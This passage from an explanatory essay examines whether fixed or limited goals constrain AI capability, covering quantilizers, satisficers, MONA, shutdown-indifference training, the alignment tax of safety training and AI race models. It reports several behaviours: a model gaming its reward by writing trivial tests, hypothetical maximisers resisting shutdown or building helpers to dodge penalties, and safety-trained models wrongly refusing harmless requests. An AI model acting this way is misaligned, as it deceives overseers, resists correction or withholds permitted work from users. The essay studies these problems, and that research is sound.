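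Instrumental convergence explains why broad abilities would be useful to a system, but not how the system would acquire them. AlphaZero could search more positions if it had more computer chips, but it couldn't learn that chips exist because its training involved only board games. Its narrowness therefore comes at least partly from what it could learn about, not just from its fixed goal. A system would also have less reason to develop broad abilities if its goal were easy to satisfy completely.

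### The price of keeping goals separate

Millidge (2023) takes a middle position in *Orthogonality is expensive*, arguing that designers could completely separate a system's goal from the rest of its intelligence, but that doing so would be inefficient.

A fully separated system would have a world model to predict the consequences of possible actions, a reward function to rank those consequences, and a planner to choose the best plan. Designers could replace the reward function without changing the other parts. However, planning every step from scratch takes an enormous amount of computing power, so designers often train systems to go straight from a situation to an action. This takes much less computation, but what the system learns then depends on its goal.

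A system that learns only what it needs for one goal may ignore facts that would matter for others, and it can't recover them later. It may also trade flexibility for speed, like a commuter who memorises the way to work instead of using a map that covers any destination. The memorised route is quicker to follow than the map, but it's useless if the office moves.

Bostrom's thesis is that an intelligent agent could exist for almost any goal. Millidge asks whether one system can stay intelligent when someone changes its goal. Every goal could have a capable agent even if no agent could switch goals without using a lot of resources. Millidge argues that flexibility takes a lot of resources, and that a system with one fixed goal can save them by specialising. That system would do worse later if the world changed and the same goal began to require abilities it had never learned.

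Millidge thinks that how much a system must give up to be general will help determine whether the future contains fully general singletons, several general systems, or a huge number of specialists. One system could do almost everything if it had to give up little, but would lose to specialists at most tasks if it had to give up a lot. Language models are some evidence that a system can gain at least some generality without giving up too much. Developers train one network on widely varied text, and users can then give it a new task by typing a sentence.

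### When aiming at the goal gets in the way

A system can also fail because it pursues its goal too directly. The classic evidence is an experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), in which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit produced the most offspring. Another version, called novelty search, favored networks whose robots finished somewhere earlier robots hadn't, regardless of the distance to the exit. A third chose the parents at random.

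In an easier maze, novelty search and the direct approach both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the direct approach. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit to reach it.

| How the networks were selected | Successful runs in the harder maze |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the robot's final position | 39 of 40 |
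| Closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 4 of 40 |

Selecting for closeness to the exit was no better than selecting at random. But novelty search also had a fixed objective, because Lehman and Stanley programmed it to look for new final positions. When they opened the outer wall so that robots could wander away forever, novelty search rarely found the exit, because there was always somewhere new to finish. The experiment is good evidence that a misleading measure of progress can ruin a search, but not that every fixed objective does.

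Later researchers had more success when they combined variety with an objective. *First return, then explore* (2021), by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, describes a program that saves the varied situations it has reached in a video game, returns to a promising one, and explores from there. The program set records on games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that earlier methods often scored nothing.

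Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues used a similar idea in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. It kept many different agents, including some that weren't the best, as starting points for new ones. Its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. A version that could build only on its latest agent improved much less. In both projects, the developers still defined success by a fixed score, and variety helped the system raise it.

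### What the 2026 proofs refute

Deutsch predicted in 2019 that to create an AGI, programmers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. AI companies have continued to train programs this way. They train models to predict text, and then to give answers that people rate highly or that a computer verifies as correct. By late 2026, these models were solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

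On December 2, an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around, and the problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases. The model constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. The paper is only five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal version of the proof, which passed three independent proof checkers.

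In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Researchers had spent decades looking for an algorithm that, like this one, uses no randomness and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

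That same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released millions of lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Because Alpöge took part in the work, the proof is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone.

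These results refute the claim that training on a fixed objective can't produce a system that creates important new knowledge. Deutsch can't easily make an exception for mathematics, because he says in Naval's *Deutsch Files III* that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics or psychology, and only the subject matter is different.

The results also count against the idea that a creative system can't be obedient, because the models solved problems that people had posed long before. If Deutsch replied that a system that does what people want isn't truly creative, his claim would be true by definition and would no longer predict that obedient systems will get stuck. His uranium example is still sound, since a machine that can't think about the necessary ideas will fail. But nobody had restricted these models to a list of permitted ideas, so they fit Pinker's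 suggestion that a system can have open-ended knowledge and limited goals.

The results don't refute Jebari and Lundborg's argument, because the models had very broad training and didn't start out as specialists. The results also don't show whether a wrapper-mind could be this creative, because a fixed training objective doesn't necessarily give the trained system a fixed goal. A model trained to predict text may not have text prediction as its goal, and it may have many competing values, as Heylighen believes.

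Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to this kind of training, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Heylighen puts theorem proving among the well-structured problems that more computing power can solve. He cites early evidence from 2026 that AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. Fixed objectives might still fail in fields where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like.

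The largest open question is whether such systems can choose worthwhile problems for themselves. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked whether a future model would count as generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. Deutsch said this would convince him. None of the 2026 results passes this test, because people had already identified all three problems as important, though the models must have chosen many smaller problems along the way, such as which intermediate result to try next.

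Researchers also choose which problems to work on, so a system that couldn't do this as well as people wouldn't be an AGI in the full sense. But a system might be able to choose problems without revising its final goal. A system with the fixed goal of finding mathematics that experts will value could choose its own problems every day. A singleton whose goal was to enforce a constitution could invent new technologies, laws and defences without questioning the constitution. Deutsch's argument would apply to this singleton only if it met a problem it couldn't solve while keeping that goal.

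## What limiting a system's goals costs in capability

Even if a fixed goal doesn't prevent general intelligence, developers may want to keep a system from pursuing its goal too far. They could give it a goal it can finish, or stop it from searching for the best possible action. Most developers today instead write rules and train a model to follow them. Any of these limits might make the system less capable, and researchers have measured how much ability some models lose in safety training.

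### Goals that a system can finish

One suggestion in AI safety is that an easy goal would limit how far an AGI improves itself. On this view, an AGI given the goal of fetching a cup of coffee would have to become about as capable as a waiter, and would then have no reason to improve further. Only an endless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would give it a reason to improve forever.

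Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* to show why capping a system's score doesn't necessarily limit what it does. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The score can't go above 1, but the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it maximises its expected score by making a full cauldron as likely as possible. Even at 99.9 percent, it can gain a little by fetching more water in case of a leak. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off too early.

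Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an unnoticed problem, and each inspection cuts that chance by 90 percent. The first inspection raises the probability of success by 9 percentage points, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.09. A maximiser with spare resources never stops inspecting. If its developers deduct 0.5 percentage points from its score for each inspection, it stops after two. However, the penalty has to cover everything the developers care about. If it applies to the maximiser's own inspections but not to those of other systems, the maximiser has a reason to build another system to do the inspecting.

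A system that would gain slightly from extra resources won't necessarily seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent may not pursue power even when it would help with one goal, because the agent has other goals it won't always sacrifice. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent the most power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A goal that is easy to achieve is therefore least reassuring in a system that could become a singleton.

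Developers could instead tell a system to stop when its expected score is good enough. Such a system is a "satisficer". *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer that can modify itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. In an example from the comments, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips goes on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9 and then, if it turns those down, 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects

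½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips,

which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for 10, and so expects 9. The satisficer can meet its target by rewriting itself.

But a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no need to rewrite itself, and one that plans its whole strategy in advance could decide to refuse the 9 without doing so. Another danger is that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, and the maximiser could keep going after the satisficer's target was met.

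Current language models don't seem to have open-ended goals. *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* suggests a few ways such goals might arise, such as training on tasks with no natural end, or rewards that keep accumulating with no penalty for taking longer. Young, who asked the question, notes that developers already train models to be helpful and that "they stop just fine", and adds that nobody has yet seen a system become a maximiser in order to reduce its uncertainty.

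An easy goal limits only what a system has reason to learn after it is given that goal. Language models get much of their ability earlier, in pretraining, so a coffee-fetching system built on one would know far more than the task requires.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the "quantilizer", a design that chooses among high-scoring actions instead of looking for the single best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works. The quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those that people would take in its position, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to the original weights.

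Let P(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer takes a with probability P(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and never takes it otherwise. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm that the score leaves out, and h(a) is never negative, then

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

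For example, if people in this position would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000 decisions. The rate is that high only if all the disastrous actions are among the top 1 percent.

We can estimate how much payoff we give up for safety by assuming that the payoffs of trusted actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top fraction q of actions then has an average payoff of φ(z)/q, where z is the cutoff payoff for that fraction and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The last column of the table subtracts the greatest possible hidden harm from this average, assuming that trusted actions cause 0.01 units of hidden harm on average.

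| q | Average payoff | Maximum harm multiplier | Guaranteed average after hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the trusted distribution) | 0 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 10 | 1.655 |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 100 | 1.665 |
| 0.001 | 3.367 | 1,000 | −6.633 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten. The first cut adds 1.755 standard deviations to the average payoff, but each later cut adds less than one standard deviation. In this example, the best guarantee is about 1.94, when q is about 0.026.

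A system's payoff grows only slowly as it searches through more actions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a standard result that the best of N random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is about 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore gets at least half the average payoff of a system that picks the best of a million actions.

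But the loss is much larger than average on the hardest tasks, because quantilizers are good at matching what a person achieves on a very good day and bad at doing what people almost never do. Suppose a scientific problem can be solved only by actions five standard deviations above the mean, which people take about once in 3.5 million tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find one about once in 35,000 tries.

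The guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. *When to use quantilization* compares several cases:

- **Hidden effects can be very bad but not good.** This is Taylor's case. Among strategies that cap how much more likely any action can become, quantilizing gets the highest score.
- **Hidden losses are limited.** The system might as well take the action with the highest score.
- **Hidden effects can be extremely good or extremely bad.** Quantilizing offers no guarantee, because it might discard low-scoring actions that do a great deal of unmeasured good. Only copying the trusted distribution is safe.

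The last case seems the most realistic for a fully general system whose actions could affect the far future. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to limited tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each of which people take 1 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, people cause the disaster once in a million tries. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 could take the dangerous action every time, since 0.01 divided by 0.01 is 1, and would then be certain to cause the disaster. A quantilizer that chose among whole three-step plans would cause it at most once in 10,000 tries, but someone would have to provide a trusted distribution of whole plans.

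Quantilizing has one clear advantage over satisficing. Building a maximiser may be a good way for a satisficer to reach its target, but people would rarely build one in their ordinary work, so a quantilizer that copied them would rarely do so either.

### When searching less hard works better

Limiting a search does less harm if the score is only a rough measure of what people want, and may even improve the results. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated choosing the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 options, where each score was the option's true value plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, the true value of the chosen option kept rising as the number of options grew. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which produces enormous errors far more often, the true value never rose significantly above zero, because the search found the option with the largest error.

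*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a system starts with a true reward of 0.31. As the system puts more weight on an imperfect score, its true reward rises to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the highest weight tried. A method that limits changes to the system to fixed bounds ends at 0.60. With a different imperfect score, however, the bounded method lowers the true reward to 0.04 while the measured reward reaches 0.87. Limits help when the worst errors are far from the system's ordinary behaviour, but not when a serious error is close to it.

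### Limits on time and scope

Another way to limit a goal is to restrict how far ahead it reaches. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose actions that maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are later rewards, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. This gives it a reason to prepare tricks that pay off several steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace all the later rewards with a single number, A, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the future. The agent then maximises r₀ + A. It can still make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

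Researchers tested MONA on a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The model earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs, as judged by high-quality tests it hadn't seen, so in this case the limit made the system more useful.

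Farquhar and colleagues still expect MONA to limit the capability of more advanced systems, which would miss excellent strategies that their overseers couldn't understand. Their example is a move AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose potential for harm is limited. MONA can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as flattering a user.

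A related design makes a system indifferent to how long it runs, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins in simple grid worlds, where pressing a button could extend the game. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between short and long games, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible in games of either length.

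This measure of usefulness doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing a short game over a more valuable long one. Suppose a short game offers 3 coins and a long one offers 10. An agent that plays each half the time and collects every coin gets a perfect score for usefulness but averages 6.5 coins. An agent that always plays the long game gets 10. For a system that runs a laboratory or a power grid, ending half of its projects early would be a serious loss, unless people made most of the decisions about when to stop.

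Developers can also limit the scope of each system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which people use many specialised AI services instead of a single general agent. One service might translate, another might design machines, and others might develop new services. Drexler argues that a system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. For instance, a translation service benefits from knowing a lot about the world, even if it uses that knowledge only to translate.

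On Drexler's account, a collection of AI services could do anything a general agent could do, and a single agent would offer no compelling extra value. That seems plausible for tasks that people can divide into clear parts, but less so for a war or a business negotiation, where the parts change quickly and someone has to coordinate them. Human coordinators may slow everything down, and an AI coordinator would need a much broader goal. Drexler also accepts that these services could make it easier to build dangerous agents.

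*Scientist AI* is a proposal to restrict a system's agency without reducing its intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI system poses the risks in question only if it combines intelligence with goals and the means to pursue them. A system that only explained and predicted could know as much as an agent. But people can remove the limit on agency without retraining the system. Even a language model that has only been pretrained can act as an agent if someone puts a goal in its input and carries out the actions it suggests.

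### From written rules to trained behaviour

Developers of language models usually start with what AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* calls a written goal specification, and rarely program a goal directly. The specification can include training guidelines and instructions that the model receives directly. OpenAI calls its guidelines a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These documents cover topics such as when a model should refuse a request and whose instructions should take priority.

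A model doesn't follow a document just because its developer has written one, so developers turn the rules into training data and rewards. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a detailed example. They wanted reasoning models to recognise harmful requests, refuse them, and suggest something safe instead. They took these steps:

1. A capable model wrote reasoning and refusals for 100 harmful requests, and the researchers trained their own models to imitate them.
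2. Another model wrote marking guides for further requests, listing details that an answer should avoid and safe advice that it could give.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored new answers. It checked whether the reasoning assessed the danger, whether any of the text was harmful, whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, and whether the answer was useful.
4. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers mixed in mathematics, programming and general problems to preserve the models' other abilities.

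The rules can change at every step. A marking guide may leave something out, or the grader may misjudge an answer. The trained model may also follow the rules in familiar situations without adopting the intended goal. Soares warns that a goal learned this way may closely match the developers' goal during training but differ sharply from it in new situations.

Recent models follow simple safety rules well. On Beyond Safe Answer, a benchmark that tests both answers and reasoning, Sun and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet's answers were safe 99 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95 percent. Their reasoning met the benchmark's standard only 49 and 40 percent of the time. After the researchers trained DeepSeek's R1 with their method, its score rose from 38 to 73 percent on reasoning and from 95 to 99 percent on answers.

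Models do much worse when rules conflict, as OpenAI's models did in the stress test by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. An institution that wanted to lock in its values would face many such conflicts, because its written rules cover only the easy cases.

### What safety training has cost

An alignment tax is the capability, speed or money that developers give up to make a system behave as intended. Early studies found that it depended on model size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gave language models a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Smaller models became significantly worse at programming, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters became noticeably better.

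The same pattern appeared when developers trained models on human ratings of their answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports severe losses in capability for small models. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved on language tests that gave them no examples and did as well as before on tests that gave them a few. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports some losses but says the researchers prevented most of them. It also warns that developers might not adopt a method that greatly reduces capability.

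*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on common sense, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), training on human feedback reduced several such abilities, and merging models was the best remedy, though a slight loss remained.

Safety training might make reasoning models less capable by interfering with the long chains of thought that make them good at hard problems. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a thousand safety examples. They used two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, which contains short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. They tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level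 science (GPQA).

DirectRefusal cut the model's harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 percent, but it also cut the average score from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent that the parent model scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8 percent of the time. In another test, SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by just one point, or two questions out of 198, but the model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent.

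Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose ability in safety training because the examples don't resemble their own writing. They had s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, reword the examples, then trained it on the reworded versions. For two of the three sets of examples, this recovered much of the loss in average score across GPQA, MATH500, school mathematics and a broad knowledge test, and the model still refused harmful requests almost as reliably.

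Sun and colleagues reduced the tax by changing the safety training updates. Each update moves the model's weights in some direction, and their method removes any component that points against the direction that improves reasoning. For example, if moving up improves reasoning and the safety update is 3 steps right and 1 step down, the method keeps the 3 steps right and drops the step down. For very small updates, this guarantees that safety training doesn't reduce performance on the reasoning problems used in training, but larger updates can still reduce it somewhat.

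The table compares average ability scores before and after safety training. The studies used different tests, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Changes use unrounded scores where available.

| Study and model | Safety training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 | −30.9 |
| Same model | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 | −7.1 |
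| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | −39.3 |
| Same model | DirectRefusal, reworded | 57.8 | 48.7 | −9.1 |
| Same model | STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | −17.1 |
| Same model | STAR-1, reworded | 57.8 | 44.1 | −13.7 |
| Same model | R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | −36.7 |
| Same model | R1-ACT, reworded | 57.8 | 42.3 | −15.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek 1.5B | SAVeR² | 45.9 | 47.4 | +1.5 |
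| DeepSeek 7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek 14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 | +0.5 |

The gains in the last rows are too small to show that safety training improves reasoning. AIME24 has only 30 questions and makes up a fifth of the average, so one extra correct answer adds 0.67 points, more than the 14-billion-parameter model's entire gain. But the results show that the loss in capability can be close to zero. Five other methods lowered the same 7-billion-parameter model's score by 2.0 to 5.6 points. For the 671-billion-parameter R1, the researchers report capability only on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where its score fell by 1.3 points.

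The capability lost to safety training also depends on the model. After training on the STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B scored 27 points lower on MATH500, but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model scored only 2.4 points lower. The two studies may have used different training settings. Xie and colleagues also limited answers to 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which might penalise models that produce longer reasoning. A large loss in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that safety training must greatly reduce capability, especially when another method nearly eliminates the loss.

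All these tests use fairly short problems, so none of them measures whether a model that follows strict rules can still complete a project that takes weeks.

### Refusing to use an ability and not having it

A model that refuses to answer a chemistry question may still be able to answer it correctly. Tests of mathematics and programming mostly miss the limits that refusals impose, because they contain few requests that a model would refuse.

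Safety training reduced the average ability of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.7 points, but it raised the share of harmless requests the model wrongly refused from about 5 to 48 percent. The refusal tests were made up largely of requests that look suspicious. Extra training on harmless requests lowered the wrongful refusal rate to 22 percent. A user whose work often looked suspicious, such as a security researcher, would find the model much less useful even though it had lost almost no ability.

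Refusals could also matter more in long projects. If a project has 100 necessary steps and a model has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing each one, it will finish about 37 percent of such projects without help.

Developers can add or remove refusals with little training. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests effectively. They think safety training may mostly activate knowledge that the model already has. Training can also remove refusals unintentionally. When other developers trained a model to reason better, producing s1.1-32B, its rate of harmful answers rose from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. Huang and colleagues then brought the rate below 1 percent with ten minutes of training on eight chips.

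The models whose mathematics scores collapsed might have lost the ability to reason, or they might have learned from the short examples to stop thinking too soon. The success of rewording suggests that the refusals themselves didn't cause most of the damage. Measuring how much retraining the models needed to recover would be a good test of whether they had lost the ability. If a few examples were enough, they probably still had the ability to reason.

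In the long run, a missing ability usually limits a system more firmly than a refusal does. People who can't retrain a model may still find prompts that get around its refusals, but adding a missing ability takes suitable data, computing power, and perhaps new discoveries. But a system that can do research might eventually acquire the ability itself, unless its goal or its developers prevent it from learning.

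A refusal can last much longer if nobody else can change the system. A singleton that preserved its values by regularly restoring tested copies could preserve its refusals in the same way. If it refused to do a certain kind of research for a million years, the world would lack the results, just as it would if the singleton had never been able to do the research.

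## Whether constraints survive competition and agreement

Suppose a singleton makes its AI systems wait for human approval before every large project. It will build more slowly, but nobody else can take advantage of the delay. If one of several rival powers adopts the same rule, the others can use the time to gain customers, territory or military strength. That power will then be under pressure to drop the rule, and if it doesn't, it may become too weak to have much influence.

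### One-off losses and slower growth

How strong this pressure is depends on whether a constraint takes away some capability once or keeps slowing growth. Imagine two powers that start out equal and grow exponentially. If one gives up 30 percent of its capability and then grows as fast as the other, it stays at 70 percent of the other's size. If its growth rate is lower by a fraction p instead, then its relative size after the leader has doubled D times is

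2^(−pD).

With 5 percent slower growth, the constrained power doubles 19 times while the leader doubles 20 times, so it ends up half as large.

| Growth rate lower by | Relative size after 20 doublings by the leader | After 100 doublings | After 200 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.0001% | Almost 0 |

For a singleton, growing 5 percent more slowly is only a delay. If its economy would otherwise double every year, growing a million times larger takes about 21 years instead of 20.

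How long this takes among rivals depends on how fast they grow. At 3 percent growth a year, roughly the recent rate of the world economy, 20 doublings take about 470 years. An AI economy that doubled every year would take 20 years.

These figures assume exponential growth, which is r = 1 in the equation dC/dt = kC^r. When r is below 1, the damage is limited: with r = 0.5, a power whose k is 5 percent lower eventually settles at about 90 percent of its rival's size. When r is above 1, even a one-off loss grows over time. Constraints are therefore most likely to survive competition if returns to self-improvement diminish.

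The measured capability losses from safety training appear to be one-off, and the best methods reduce them to nearly zero. But a one-off loss can turn into slower growth if a constrained system does the research that produces its successor. If each generation inherited the earlier losses and added another 1 percent, capability would fall to half of what it would otherwise be after about 70 generations. The loss would stay at 1 percent if developers started each generation from an unconstrained model.

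In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that values would mostly stop outcompeting one another if AI systems were equally good at pursuing instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, whatever their final goals were. The world's values might then stabilise without much effort, provided that people had also stopped ageing, had invented every important technology, and could easily align AI with any goal.

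A constraint can break this condition even if a difference in final goals doesn't. A system that must never deceive anyone, or must wait for a person's approval, has fewer ways to gather resources than a system without such rules, whatever their final goals.

Some constraints, however, may help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people joined Anthropic, the company he runs, because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This works for practices that recruits and customers can see and care about, but it is less likely to protect a restriction on internal research that nobody outside the company notices.

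### If a singleton meets a rival

A singleton has no rivals at home, but it might eventually meet one from elsewhere. In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, Tyler accepts that a single agent in charge of everything could pursue almost any goal, but worries that wiring obedience to humans into a superintelligence might handicap it later. Humans are badly suited to space travel, so a civilisation that kept them around might stay on its home planet, where a large meteorite could hit it. It would also be at a disadvantage against aliens without such ties. Tyler illustrates this with a scene from *Superman II* in which a villain realises that Superman cares about people and attacks him through them.

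Tyler goes further, suggesting that almost any departure from nature's "utility function", which he describes in terms of generating entropy, is a competitive weakness. He expects that if two superintelligences with incompatible goals met, one would eventually displace the other. He thinks we are unlikely to meet aliens soon, but wants people to consider the possibility before settling on a goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also make an exception for aliens in their claims about stability, since aliens might already be more powerful at first contact.

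Tyler is right that being a singleton on Earth doesn't remove all competition, but looking after people would probably handicap a superintelligence less than he suggests. It could protect humans on Earth and deflect meteorites while sending uncrewed spacecraft to other stars.

Exponential growth also can't continue indefinitely in space, because nothing can travel faster than light. Suppose two civilisations set out towards each other at the same time, and one expands 5 percent more slowly. When they meet, the slower one will have covered 0.95/1.95, or about 49 percent, of the distance between them. If one instead set out a thousand years late, the meeting point would move by only about 500 light years, even if both travelled at close to the speed of light. Neither loss compounds, unlike the loss from slower exponential growth.

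When two civilisations meet, the outcome depends on how easy it is to defend territory. If defenders have a large advantage, the slower civilisation keeps nearly half the territory. If attackers have the advantage, a small difference in military technology could decide who wins. Two civilisations that had invented everything useful would have equally good military technology, unless one had banned research that led to better weapons. A permanent ban on learning is therefore a more dangerous handicap than concern for people, which mainly uses up resources.

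A singleton could add an exception to the ban on weapons research that would apply if it detected aliens. But anyone who wanted to end the ban would then have a reason to fake evidence of aliens.

Tyler's argument also leaves open what the singleton should protect. If people gave up their values so that their successors could beat aliens, those values would be lost whether or not the aliens ever came.

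### The race to finish first

Rivals might abandon constraints long before any of them dominates. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).

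The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

We can solve for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose

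s = μ/(ne),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e),

with the same maximum. If everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is complete, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team. Any more, and the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is complete (e = 1) and μ = 1.

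| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 91% |

In this model, more teams and more knowledge make the race more dangerous, while lower enmity makes it much safer. If two uninformed teams each valued a rival's safe success half as much as their own, both would take complete precautions. They would also do so with complete enmity if μ were 2 instead of 1.

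An extra team can occasionally help. With μ = 1, an enmity of 0.1 and teams that know only their own capability, a third team lowers the risk from about 39 to 37.5 percent. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions.

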